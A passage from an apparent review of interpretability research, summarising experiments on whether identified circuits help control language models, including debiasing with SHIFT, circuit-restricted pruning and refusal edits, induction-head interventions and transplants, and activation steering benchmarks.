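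The lookup layers were also identified through manual analysis that built on years of research into factual recall. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the value of understanding what each stage does than for running a standard discovery algorithm and editing whatever ranks highest.

Further training poses another problem for lasting control because it changes the components that engineers have located. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) examines what goes wrong when engineers locate components only once, before training. In its experiments, gradient-based localization was better at predicting which components would matter after the update.

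### Removing features that people judge irrelevant

Marks and colleagues describe a case where inspecting a circuit clearly helped. Their method, SHIFT, removes a classifier's dependence on something it should ignore. They trained classifiers on top of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B to tell from a short biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so a classifier could score perfectly by detecting gender alone. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

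Standard remedies need some labelled examples in which gender and profession come apart. SHIFT does without them:

1. Find the sparse feature circuit behind the classifier's answers on the biased data.
2. Have a person inspect each feature and decide whether it is relevant to profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the final classification layer on the same biased data.

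The circuit had 67 features in Pythia, of which Marks and colleagues judged 55 irrelevant, and 46 in Gemma, of which they judged 43 irrelevant. Many of these promoted words associated with women in biographies of women. The table gives accuracy in per cent for whichever of the four groups (male and female professors, male and female nurses) did worst:

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
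| Original classifier | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| Neurons most responsible for gender removed | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Features most responsible for gender removed | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Concept bottleneck | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 91.9 | 93.1 |

The concept bottleneck, a rival method that needs no circuit, trains a classifier whose only input is how closely the text matches each of a list of chosen concepts. Marks and colleagues also compared SHIFT with methods that used the neurons and features most responsible for gender. These methods had an advantage over SHIFT because the researchers used the balanced data to pick the neurons and features. People who had never seen that data chose features about as well. Human judgement did not help with neurons, because the researchers could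 interpret almost none of them.

After retraining, the Pythia classifier's accuracy on profession had risen from 61.9% to 93.1%. Its answers matched the person's gender 52.0% of the time, close to chance, down from 87.4%. Retraining on the biased data did not bring the bias back because the model no longer supplied the features that carried it. Retraining was essential in Gemma because removing 43 features also damaged the classifier's ability to recognise professions. Without it, SHIFT did much worse than the concept bottleneck.

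SHIFT meets most of the premises, but under favourable conditions. The classifier had a single task, the unwanted signal was easy for a person to recognise, and someone could inspect every feature in the circuit. SHIFT used the circuit as a list of features to inspect, and the connections between them did not affect the choice of which features to remove. Those features have to be set to zero each time the model runs, so the retrained layer is the only change to the weights.

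The damage an intervention does to other behaviour depends on the units of the circuit, and may also depend on the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. With all three algorithms, removing the targeted knowledge did less damage to the rest in models whose representations of different knowledge overlapped less. If a model stores wanted and unwanted knowledge together, even locating the unwanted knowledge perfectly would not make it possible to remove it without affecting the rest.

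### Circuits against simpler ways of choosing parts

Seth and colleagues used their CircuitKIT library to compare circuits with other ways of selecting parts of a model. They tried three interventions, mainly with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

The first was pruning, which removes the parts that seem least important. Each run removed 30% of the heads and MLP blocks, chosen using the scores from a different selection method. Before pruning, the model answered 75.5% of the questions correctly and had a perplexity of about 11 on Wikipedia text.

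| Selection method | Uses circuit discovery | Accuracy kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | No | 102.7% | 94 |
| IBCircuit | Yes | 98.6% | 156 |
| EAP-GP | Yes | 92.7% | 56 |
| EAP | Yes | 86.6% | 90 |
| EAP-IG | Yes | 57.1% | 36 |
| Random | No | 51.9% | 340,000 |
| Contextual decomposition | Yes | 50.2% | 1,407 |
| Weight magnitude | No | 50.1% | 3,335 |

EAP-GP is a variant of EAP-IG that follows a different path between the two prompts. Taylor is a standard pruning criterion that uses gradients to estimate how much removing each part would change the loss. Taylor beat every circuit method on accuracy, although three came reasonably close and did far better than random pruning.

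The differences among the circuit methods are just as important. Keeping half of 75.5% means an accuracy of about 38%, which is worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions. The model pruned with EAP-IG, the best method on average in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, reached only about 43%. Ranking the methods by perplexity gives yet another order, with EAP-IG first. Even the models that kept their accuracy on BoolQ were much worse at predicting ordinary text than before pruning.

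Across ten selectors, those whose circuits were more faithful, meaning they better reproduced the model's behaviour under patching, tended to keep less accuracy after pruning (rank correlation −0.78). This is probably because patching between two prompts leaves in place whatever they have in common, whereas pruning removes parts of the model entirely.

The second intervention was quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory. Seth and colleagues used the circuit to choose which components would keep higher precision. They found no significant disadvantage over treating all components alike, but no clear advantage either. Faithfulness under patching again failed to predict which selectors preserved accuracy, but faithfulness under zero ablation did, with a correlation of 0.73 across nine selectors. This may be because setting a value to zero is more like the damage from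 rounding than patching is.

The third intervention, selective fine-tuning, is the most direct test of the argument that locating a behaviour helps to change it. Seth and colleagues trained the model on 500 BoolQ questions and let only 30% of the weights change. They chose those weights either with a circuit or at random, and also trained the whole model for comparison. Before training, the model scored 41.3% under this experiment's test procedure.

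| Circuit method | Accuracy, circuit weights | Accuracy, random weights | Accuracy, all weights | Perplexity, circuit / random / all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBCircuit | 69.7% | 66.7% | 67.7% | 12.1 / 11.7 / 14.2 |
| EAP-IG | 67.0% | 66.3% | 66.3% | 12.0 / 13.9 / 20.6 |
| EAP | 65.3% | 65.7% | 68.3% | 14.1 / 13.8 / 22.0 |

The largest gain over updating randomly chosen weights was three percentage points, or nine of the 300 test questions. Across 16 combinations of selector and model, the average difference was −0.1 points. Freezing 70% of the weights during the update protected the model's general ability to predict text, but it worked about as well when those weights were chosen at random.

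Seth and colleagues ran each intervention with a single random seed. Their figures for pruning and fine-tuning come from one model and one task, though they say the pattern broadly recurred in a second model and on a second task. They built the library to make circuits useful, so they had no obvious motive to report a null result.

### Edits that strengthen refusal

Another paper from the same company, Lexsi Labs, is more favourable to circuits. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, edited weights to make models refuse more harmful requests of a given kind. The danger with such edits is that the model starts refusing harmless requests too. They used EAP-IG to select less than 5% of the weights and compared the result with a similar edit to the whole model. They also edited the parts that EAP-IG ranked lowest. The table gives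 refusal rates in per cent for the edit aimed at requests about crime:

| Weights edited | Llama-3.2-3B, harmful | Llama-3.2-3B, harmless | Gemma-3-4B, harmful | Gemma-3-4B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 0.6 | 34.8 | 0.4 |
| All | 80.8 | 37.4 | 88.8 | 7.8 |
| Circuit | 80.4 | 1.8 | 88.2 | 1.2 |
| Lowest-ranked parts | 91.2 | 23.8 | 91.0 | 12.8 |

In these cases, restricting the edit to the circuit increased refusals of harmful requests nearly as much as an unrestricted edit, with far fewer refusals of harmless ones. Across six models and five kinds of request, the models refused 1.0% to 10.6% of harmless requests after restricted edits, compared with 2.4% to 37.4% after unrestricted ones. The restricted edits were more selective partly because their effect was weaker. For health requests in Llama-3.2-3B, the restricted edit raised refusals of harmful requests only to 34.4%,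 while the unrestricted edit raised them to 64%.

Editing the lowest-ranked parts also changed the behaviour, in Gemma for all five kinds of request. The circuit was therefore not the only place where an edit could work, a result much like that of Hase and colleagues. But those edits usually caused more refusals of harmless requests in Gemma, and in Llama most of them had a weaker effect on harmful requests. So the choice of weights mattered here, mainly because it affected how often the model refused harmless requests.

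Kasliwal and colleagues used one random seed and relied on automatic classifiers to identify refusals. They also did not compare against a random set of weights of the same size, a control that did as well as the circuit in CircuitKIT's fine-tuning experiment. The lowest-ranked parts are an imperfect substitute, because they are chosen for their low rank and may be unusually poor places to edit.

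## Suppressing, strengthening and installing induction circuits

Researchers understand the induction circuit better than any other circuit in language models. If understanding a circuit lets people control a model's behaviour, that should be easiest to show with induction. Different teams have tried to weaken induction heads to stop models repeating themselves, to strengthen them through the training data, and to put a working circuit into a model that has not yet learned one.

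### Weakening induction heads to stop repetition

Language models sometimes repeat a word or phrase until they reach a length limit. Induction heads are a plausible cause, because every repetition gives them another match to copy from. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*. They asked five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters to repeat a token a set number of times, from 2 to 512. The models usually repeated it too many times, and the excess was much larger at high targets. With rare tokens, they often stopped too early.

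The researchers identified induction heads by activation patching on random tokens, and took the 2% of heads that did most to restore the copied token's logit. They then tracked how much of all the heads' influence came from this group at each step t of generation:

share(t) = Σ_(induction heads) |effect at t| / Σ_(all heads) |effect at t|

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share rose sharply during runaway repetition and stayed fairly low on ordinary benchmark questions. The proposed remedy divides each induction head's output at the t-th generated token by log(t + 2), without changing the weights. With natural logarithms, the divisor is about 1.1 at the first token, 2.5 at the tenth and 6.2 at the 512th, where the heads contribute about a sixth of their usual output.

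Wang and colleagues write that the model then followed repetition counts accurately up to 512. But in their comparison of different divisors, the model produced only 118.9 repetitions when asked for 512. Dividing the heads' output by t, which weakens them much faster, gave 186.7, and halving it throughout did not stop the runaway repetition. The intervention therefore ended the loop, as the theory predicts, but did not make the model repeat the token the right number of times.

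Perplexity on stories, technical writing and dialogue rose only from 2.21 to 2.25. That is weak evidence about whether the method impairs legitimate copying, which the researchers did not measure, though they acknowledge that the method could weaken in-context learning. The divisor depends only on how much the model has written, so it would weaken the heads just as much near the end of a long quotation the user had asked for.

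### The cost to useful copying

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* measured that downside in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers took 100 texts in which the model had begun to repeat itself and ablated heads from that point on. Removing the 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores cut repetition sharply. But removing random heads also reduced it somewhat, and when the researchers removed a larger share of the induction heads, some of the repetition returned.

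They also tested the model on pattern tasks like those of Crosbie and Shutova, in which it labels strings such as X H X H after seeing ten examples. Removing the same 3% of heads reduced its accuracy on patterned strings by 53 to 77 percentage points. The heads that sustain repetition also recognise patterns, so removing them has a large side effect.

The same study found a gentler intervention in the MLP blocks. It ranked neurons by how much more active they were in the 30 tokens after repetition began than in the 30 before, and ablated 250 of them at a time:

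| Neurons ablated | Repetition | Patterned strings labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layers | Reduced | Down 2 to 7 points |
| Last layers | Reduced by up to 40% | Down 38 to 68 points |

Ablating the middle-layer neurons also lowered a standard translation score by less than one point. Intervening outside the induction circuit therefore controlled repetition better. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models* (2025) also avoids targeting induction heads and reduces repetition by switching off learned features.

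Some repetition may not involve induction at all. According to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) distinguishes two mechanisms. When the prompt contains repetition, a specialised circuit of heads and MLP blocks continues it with high confidence. Loops that arise without such a prompt use no dedicated circuit, and attention collapses onto uninformative tokens such as line breaks. Wang and colleagues studied repetition that the prompt had requested, so their remedy may do little for loops that start on their own.

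Suppressing induction during training harms performance even more. The model that Şahin and colleagues trained with less pressure to copy had a loss of 3.76 on held-out text after 5,000 steps, compared with 2.67 for their ordinary model and 2.70 for the one with random omissions. Its perplexity was about 43, against 14 for the ordinary model. Among the few-shot tasks whose answers appear in the prompt, it also did worse on nearly all of those where the difference was significant. Knowing how the circuit works lets us predict where performance will drop, but ordinary text contains so much repetition that a model does much worse when it loses the ability to copy.

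### Adding practice at copying to the training data

If induction helps in-context learning, extra training on it might help more. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* tested this with Bi-Induct, a method that mixes short copying exercises into ordinary training text. Each exercise consists of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. A second version repeats the tokens in reverse order, and a third picks one of the two orders at random for each exercise.

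The chance of inserting an exercise before each natural passage started at 50% and fell steadily to zero by the end of training. This schedule was meant to encourage induction early, when models normally learn it, and then shift training to natural text. The researchers trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. At each size, every version received the same number of updates, and so the same compute. The exercises therefore displaced some natural text, as they would for a developer with a fixed compute budget.

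At the two smaller model sizes, the exercises had roughly the intended effect. Induction appeared two or three layers earlier, and slightly more layers contained a head with a positive induction score. At 1 billion parameters the effect reversed, and the model trained only on natural text had stronger early induction heads. Induction heads appeared in 12 of its layers, compared with 6 in the model trained on forward copies. Reversed exercises did not produce heads that copy backwards at any size. The highest score for such a head was about 0.04 out of 1. Choosing training data to produce a particular mechanism was therefore unreliable.

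Few-shot performance hardly changed. The table gives average scores on 14 standard benchmarks, with the best of the three versions of Bi-Induct at each size, and perplexity on held-out natural text for the version with forward copies:

| Parameters | Benchmarks, natural text only | Benchmarks, best Bi-Induct | Perplexity, natural text only | Perplexity, forward copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 22.7 | 22.5 | 21.8 | 25.8 |
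| 0.5 billion | 23.6 | 23.9 | 16.0 | 17.9 |
| 1 billion | 24.2 | 24.3 | 14.1 | 14.9 |

On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the versions did about equally well in the smaller sizes. At 1 billion parameters, the version trained on natural text alone did clearly better. The increase in perplexity shrank from 18% in the smallest models to 6% in the largest. Some of this increase may come from the loss of natural text, which the study can't rule out because it had no version that replaced the same amount of text with something unrelated to copying.

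### Present and load-bearing mechanisms

*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* distinguishes between a mechanism being present and being load-bearing to explain why more induction did not bring better learning. An induction mechanism is present if heads score highly on a copying test. It is load-bearing for a task if removing those heads lowers performance on the task more than removing random heads does. Measuring attention can establish only that a mechanism is present, and an intervention is needed to show that it is load-bearing.

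The researchers removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer (at least one per layer) and tested the models again on the 19 simpler tasks. Each cell gives the percentage change from the model's intact score, with the change after removing the same number of random heads in brackets:

| Training data | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6 (+17.0) | −14.6 (−4.2) | −19.5 (−4.0) |
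| Forward copies | −4.9 (+7.3) | −10.3 (+3.8) | −14.5 (−2.6) |
| Reversed copies | −5.3 (+5.3) | −8.3 (−1.2) | −12.9 (+0.7) |
| Mixed | −19.2 (0.0) | −12.5 (0.0) | −8.7 (−4.0) |

At every size, the model trained only on natural text lost the most. The researchers conclude that training on natural text makes the model depend on a few heads, whereas training on the exercises produces extra heads that serve as backups.

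The evidence for this ranking is weaker than it looks. Removing random heads from the smallest naturally trained model raised its score by 17%, so some of the differences at that size are probably noise. At 0.5 billion parameters, subtracting the effect of random removal changes the order, so that the model trained on forward copies loses 14.1 points and the naturally trained one loses 10.4. The largest models fit the ranking better, with losses of 11.9 and 15.5 points respectively.

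A small drop is also ambiguous, because spare heads may compensate for the ones removed. The model may then depend on induction but not on any particular head. The explanation that early exercises cause other heads to become backups is a guess, which the researchers say they could test by tracking the heads throughout training.

The distinction matters when trying to control a model by encouraging a mechanism, because raising a head's score doesn't guarantee that the model will use the head for anything else. Likewise, a developer who weakens a head the model doesn't rely on should expect little change in behaviour.

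### Transplanting an induction circuit

The most successful attempt to control induction puts the circuit into a model before training starts. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) began by studying pre-pretraining, a short phase of training on one body of text before the main training on another. They trained a model with 127 million parameters, the donor, on up to 100 million words. They then replaced its tokenizer, embeddings and output layer with new ones and trained the resulting model on different English text.

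The reset removes everything tied to the donor's vocabulary, but the donor's remaining weights still helped considerably. After 10 million words of main training, perplexity was up to 45% lower than for a model that started from random weights. Donors trained on German lowered it by up to 35%, and those trained on Turkish by up to 37%, so most of the benefit could not have come from knowing English. Donors trained on Shuffle-Dyck, a formal language of matching brackets, lowered it by only 11%.

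Induction was a plausible explanation because an induction circuit works for any tokens. The English donor already had such a circuit, and the model kept it in nearly the same heads across three random seeds for the main training. Without a donor, three runs from the same random starting weights had no induction head in common.

Fittschen and colleagues then tested the explanation in both directions. Grafting copies chosen parts of the donor into an otherwise random model. Re-drawing gives those parts new random weights in the donor and keeps everything else. They trained each model on 30 million words and calculated

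share of the gain = (P_random − P_model) / (P_random − P_donor)

where P is perplexity. The random start reached a perplexity of 88.4 and the full donor 70.9, so one percentage point of the gain is worth about 0.18 points of perplexity.

| Parts | Gain when grafted | Gain left when re-drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 14% | 30% |
| 2 previous-token and 4 induction heads | 15% | 59% |
| Layer 0 and these 6 heads | 79% | 6% |
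| Layer 0 and 6 random heads | 37% | 28% |
| 6 random heads | −12% | 97% |

Layer 0, the first of the model's 12 layers, and the six heads together make up 9.5% of the donor's weights outside the embeddings and output layer, but copying them provides most of the benefit. Copying the rest of the donor without them helps little. The random heads came from the same layers as the circuit's heads, so the number and location of the copied weights alone do not explain the 79%.

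This experiment avoids the problem that Hase and colleagues found with edits to facts, where changing almost any layer worked. Here the choice of parts made a large difference, and the same parts mattered in both the grafts and the re-drawn weights.

### What the first layer supplies

Layer 0 alone recovers 14% of the gain and the six heads alone recover 15%, but together they recover 79%, because the heads depend on two signals that layer 0 writes.

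The previous-token heads need a constant. In this model, the attention heads rotate pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle that grows with position. A head's score then depends on the contents of the two positions and on the distance between them. To look exactly one place back whatever the tokens are, a head needs queries and keys that barely vary with the text. If they are constant, the score depends only on the distance Δ:

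score(Δ) = Σ_p A_p cos(θ_p Δ − φ_p)

Here θ_p is the speed at which pair p rotates, and the weights determine A_p and φ_p. In the donor, the fast-rotating pairs make the score peak at a distance of one. The slow pairs hardly rotate over short distances, so they subtract about the same amount everywhere and push the scores at other positions below zero.

The constant comes from layer 0's MLP block, which adds nearly the same vector at every position. When the researchers set this block's output to zero in the donor, one previous-token head's attention to the preceding token fell from 0.99 to 0.03, and an induction head's prefix-matching score fell from 0.70 to 0.03. When they replaced the output with its average, which keeps only the constant, the attention was 1.00 and the prefix-matching score was 0.80.

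The induction heads also need the current token's identity, which three attention heads in layer 0 copy into the residual stream. Removing layer 0's attention left the previous-token head intact but lowered the induction head's score to 0.22.

The standard diagram of an induction circuit shows two heads and omits the constant. That is enough to explain what the circuit computes, but installing only those heads would produce a circuit that barely works. Patching between two prompts would also tend to miss the constant, because it is the same in both. Building a circuit is a stricter test of a description than ablation, because the builder has to supply any part the description leaves out.

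### Building the circuit by hand

The grafted weights could still have carried some hidden knowledge of language. To rule this out, Fittschen and colleagues wrote the circuit into a random model themselves, without copying any of the donor's weights:

1. Three heads in layer 0 copy the current token's identity into a reserved part of the residual stream.
2. The MLP block in layer 0 adds the constant.
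3. Two previous-token heads use the constant to attend one place back, and write that token's identity into a second reserved part.
4. Four induction heads match the current token against that second part and copy the token they find.

Before any training, the four induction heads had prefix-matching scores between 0.74 and 0.81. After training on 30 million words, the model reached a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the full donor. That is 102% of the full donor's gain, a difference within the variation between random seeds.

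This result is one of the most direct demonstrations that researchers understand a circuit well enough to build it and predict its effect. The method still depended on a donor model, because the researchers took several measurements from it and put their attention heads in the same places. They tested the circuit in only one small architecture and measured only perplexity, so nobody knows whether it also improves few-shot learning.

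### Why the head start fades

An ordinary model learns induction anyway. In a longer run, the donor's advantage peaked at about 30% while only the model with the donor's weights had induction heads, and mostly closed between 15 and 30 million words, as the model with a random start formed its own. The table shows how much two donors, each trained on 100 million words, lowered perplexity in separate runs of different lengths:

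| Words of main training | English donor | Shuffle-Dyck donor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 45% | 3% |
| 30 million | 21% | 8% |
| 100 million | 3% | 4% |
| 300 million | 1% | 3% |

By 300 million words, the English donor's remaining advantage is within the variation between seeds, so the transplant has lasting value only if training stops early, for instance because little text exists in a language. At that point, the bracket-language donor gives the better start, although it had no induction circuit to pass on. Fittschen and colleagues did not identify what it passed on instead.

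A poorly trained donor can also worsen performance. Donors trained on only one million words of English, German or Turkish raised perplexity by 24% to 51% after 10 or 30 million words of main training, and the researchers could not explain why.

### Copying built into the architecture

Building induction into a model can help more where data is scarcer than in language modelling. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that learn a new task from a record of their own attempts, without any change to their weights. These agents are hard to train because they need the complete learning histories of other algorithms on many tasks, and because small changes to the training settings can stop the ability from appearing.

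The researchers gave a transformer with 20 million parameters a layer whose attention pattern is fixed in advance. This layer finds earlier points in the record where the last few entries match the current ones, and attends to what followed. The model learns only how to use what the layer retrieves. The agent had to find a hidden square on a 9 × 9 grid in one task, and a key and then a door in another.

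On the grid, random search found good training settings for the modified agent after about 20 attempts, but needed more than 400 for the ordinary agent. On the key task, the modified agent came close to the best possible score with 7.5 million recorded steps, while the ordinary agent failed with the same data. The earlier study that introduced the training method used about 205 million steps, 27 times as many. The layer also seems safe to add. When the researchers shuffled its attention pattern so that it retrieved the wrong entries, the agent scored 0.51, compared with 0.52 for an agent without the layer.

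These were toy tasks, and neither agent could generalise from only ten training goals. Every run ended after 10,000 updates, so the experiments don't show whether the advantage would fade with longer training, as it did in the language models.

In one case, the benefit of built-in copying did last. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a second output layer that points to an earlier position and proposes the token there. The final prediction mixes the two sources:

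p(token) = (1 − λ) · p_usual(token) + λ · p_copy(token)

The model learns how large λ should be at each position. In models with 1.7 billion parameters and ordinary attention, this version reached the standard model's final loss 1.25 times faster and averaged 63.1 on seven benchmarks, compared with 62.5 for the standard model. It also copied random sequences better. On a 128-token test, it had 4 induction heads of its own, while standard models had 13 to 15, because the built-in part did much of the copying that those heads do in standard models.

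Most of the gain, however, came from the training signal that passes back through the copying layer, rather than from copying itself. During training, the error signal passes back from tens of thousands of logits to a much narrower vector, and the usual output layer loses more than 99% of the signal's magnitude. The copying layer preserves more of it because it chooses among positions in the text, which are far fewer than the tokens in the vocabulary. When Godey and Artzi blocked the signal that flows back through the copying layer, most of the benefit disappeared. The copying layer also brought no improvement in models that read single bytes, whose vocabulary of 257 is too small to create the bottleneck.

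## Steering a model through its activations

Steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs by altering its activations, leaving its weights unchanged. Its simplest form requires only two sets of example texts and a choice of layer, with no need to know which heads or MLP blocks produce the behaviour. A circuit-based method of control therefore has to outperform both this simple method and the even simpler one of asking for the behaviour in the prompt.

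### Steering vectors and feature clamping

A steering vector is a direction v in the residual stream that makes a behaviour more likely when someone adds it:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the residual stream at one position in a chosen layer, and the coefficient λ sets the strength of the push. A negative λ pushes the model away from the behaviour. Researchers usually apply the same push at every position.

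The most common recipe for v takes the difference between two averages:

v = (average of h over texts that show the behaviour) − (average of h over texts that don't)

What the two sets of texts share cancels out, but every difference between them stays in v, including unintended ones. If all the formal examples were about law and all the casual ones about sport, a vector meant to make writing more formal would also push it towards law. Function vectors also come from averaging, but over the outputs of particular attention heads.

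Sparse autoencoders offer ready-made directions. In feature clamping, a researcher fixes the strength of one learned feature at a chosen value α, whatever the text. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, do this by splitting the activation into features, overwriting one strength, recombining the features and adding back the part that the autoencoder failed to reproduce. All the other terms cancel, so the result is

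h′ = h + (α − f_i(h)) v_i

where f_i(h) is the feature's original strength and v_i its direction. Clamping is therefore steering with a coefficient that depends on the token. With α = 100, it adds 70 v_i where the feature already had a strength of 30, and 100 v_i where the feature was inactive.

### When steering is too strong or misses

If λ is too small, the output doesn't visibly change, and if it is too large, the model drifts off the subject and eventually writes nonsense. Layer normalisation is partly responsible for this breakdown, because when it rescales the stream after a large push, everything else in the stream shrinks. Suppose that h has length 100, and that v has length 1 and is perpendicular to h. After rescaling, the original content keeps a fraction 100/√(100² + λ²) of its strength, which is 98% at λ = 20, 71% at λ = 100 and 20% at λ = 500.

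Even at a well-chosen strength, a vector that helps on average may do nothing on some prompts and push others the wrong way. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) looked for the cause by testing Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about a chatbot's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences within individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of example were well separated along v. Braun concludes that some behaviours are not represented along a single line, so no single vector can capture them well.

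Braun also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven prompt styles. The vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well, so a vector can steer a behaviour successfully without being the model's only direction for it.

### The comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering methods against the obvious alternatives. They took 500 concepts from the labels of autoencoder features and asked each method to make Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

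score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a method gains nothing by forcing the concept into gibberish. The researchers also used AUROC to measure how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text. AUROC is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, and guessing gives 0.5.

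| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained low-rank edits to activations) | – | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning all weights (smaller model only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
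| Autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting scored highest, followed by the fine-tuning methods, and most steering methods scored far lower. Increasing the steering strength lowered the instruction-following score for every steering method. In the earlier layers, the score for including the concept rose at first, then fell when the steering became too strong.

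Later results have narrowed the gap. Wu and colleagues had suspected that poor labels explained part of the autoencoders' poor performance, and Jørgensen and Hansen looked for better ones. They matched features of Gemma-2-9B to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, kept the 50 best matches and tuned the clamping value for each feature. On several of the sites, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. But Jørgensen and Hansen picked concepts that suited the features, while AxBench gave each method a fixed list. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than it had in AxBench, which suggests that they were easier, and it still outperformed the features. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage and consider it more useful for research than for products.

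Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, asked what a prompt does to the activations that a steering vector does not. They fed a model the same response twice, once after a prompt that asked for a trait such as flattery and once after a prompt that didn't, and subtracted the activations. The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. Ordinary steering pushes equally hard everywhere, so it can't reproduce this pattern. Their replacement computes the strength at each position from the activation there:

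h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

The researchers train w, b and v to imitate the effect of a prompt. The method beat earlier steering methods and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on a test of steering personality. It needs a prompt that works, because its training data are the model's responses to that prompt. It can outperform the prompt because the researchers can discard the responses in which prompting failed.

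None of the improvements came from a circuit, but they mean that the 2025 ranking no longer holds for every kind of steering. It is still a reason for caution about the simple kinds.

### A direction that reveals and a direction that changes

In AxBench, the linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but could hardly steer the model towards them. Similarly, choosing autoencoder features by how well they detect a concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, while steering got slightly worse.

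For example, suppose the stream has two coordinates. The first holds s + n, where s is the strength of the property and n is something unrelated, and the second holds n alone. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which recovers s exactly, so its direction is (1, −1). But changing s moves the stream along (1, 0). Steering along the probe's direction also lowers the second coordinate, which disturbs whatever later layers use n for. A difference of averages gives (1, 0), provided n has the same average in both sets of examples.

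A direction can also fail to steer because later layers don't use it for the behaviour in question. Reading the activations at one layer cannot rule this out. The researcher has to trace the direction's effect on later layers, and knowledge of circuits might help with this.

### How a steering vector acts through attention

A vector added to the residual stream could change where a later attention head attends, through the queries and keys, or what the head carries over, through the values. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) measured these effects separately for a vector that affects refusal, in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Steering lost an average of 8.83% of its effect when they held all attention weights as they were without steering, compared with 64% when they held the value vectors instead.

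The formulas for an attention head suggest why. If every position receives the same push λv, the output of a head with value and output matrices W_V and W_O changes by

Σ_j weight(i, j) · W_O W_V λv = λ W_O W_V v

because the weights add up to one. The push gets through in full wherever the head attends. For the scores, write M for W_Qᵀ W_K. The steered score is then

(x_i + λv)ᵀ M (x_j + λv) = x_iᵀMx_j + λvᵀMx_j + λx_iᵀMv + λ²vᵀMv

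If we ignore layer normalisation and position information, the last two terms are the same for every position j, so the softmax cancels them and only λvᵀMx_j can redirect the head's attention. The algebra doesn't prove that this term is small, and Cheng and colleagues studied only one behaviour. Still, an induction head depends on matching a query to the right key, and adding a constant vector seems poorly suited to controlling that match.

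### Choosing attention heads by their causal effect

Researchers can also steer the outputs of selected heads instead of the whole stream, and then they have to decide which heads. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, choose them by activation patching. Most earlier circuit searches relied on a single correct next word, but this method scores whole responses:

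1. Write two prompts that differ only in the wanted property, such as "Respond in prose" and "Respond in verse" before the same question, and save the model's response to each.
2. Run the model on the prose prompt, but replace one head's output with its value from the verse prompt.
3. Subtract the log probability of the prose response from that of the verse response. A head scores highly if patching it favours the verse.
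4. Repeat for every head, average over 50 pairs of prompts, and steer the highest-scoring heads.

They compared this ranking with one from probes, which puts first the heads whose activations best distinguish the two kinds of text. The tests covered verse, refusal and flattery in three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. A steered response counted as a success only if a judge model gave it top marks for the property, for relevance and for fluency. The table averages over three ways of steering and over 120 combinations of strength and number of heads:

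| How the heads were chosen | Average success |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.40 |
| Attribution patching (the gradient estimate) | 0.40 |
| Probes | 0.34 |
| Random choice | 0.27 |
| Setting each head's output to zero | 0.26 |

The averages are low because they include many settings that were far too weak or too strong. With good settings, steering at most 5% of the heads succeeded at least 80% of the time in all but one combination of model and task. So the causal ranking helped, and the gradient estimate, which takes less compute, worked as well as full patching.

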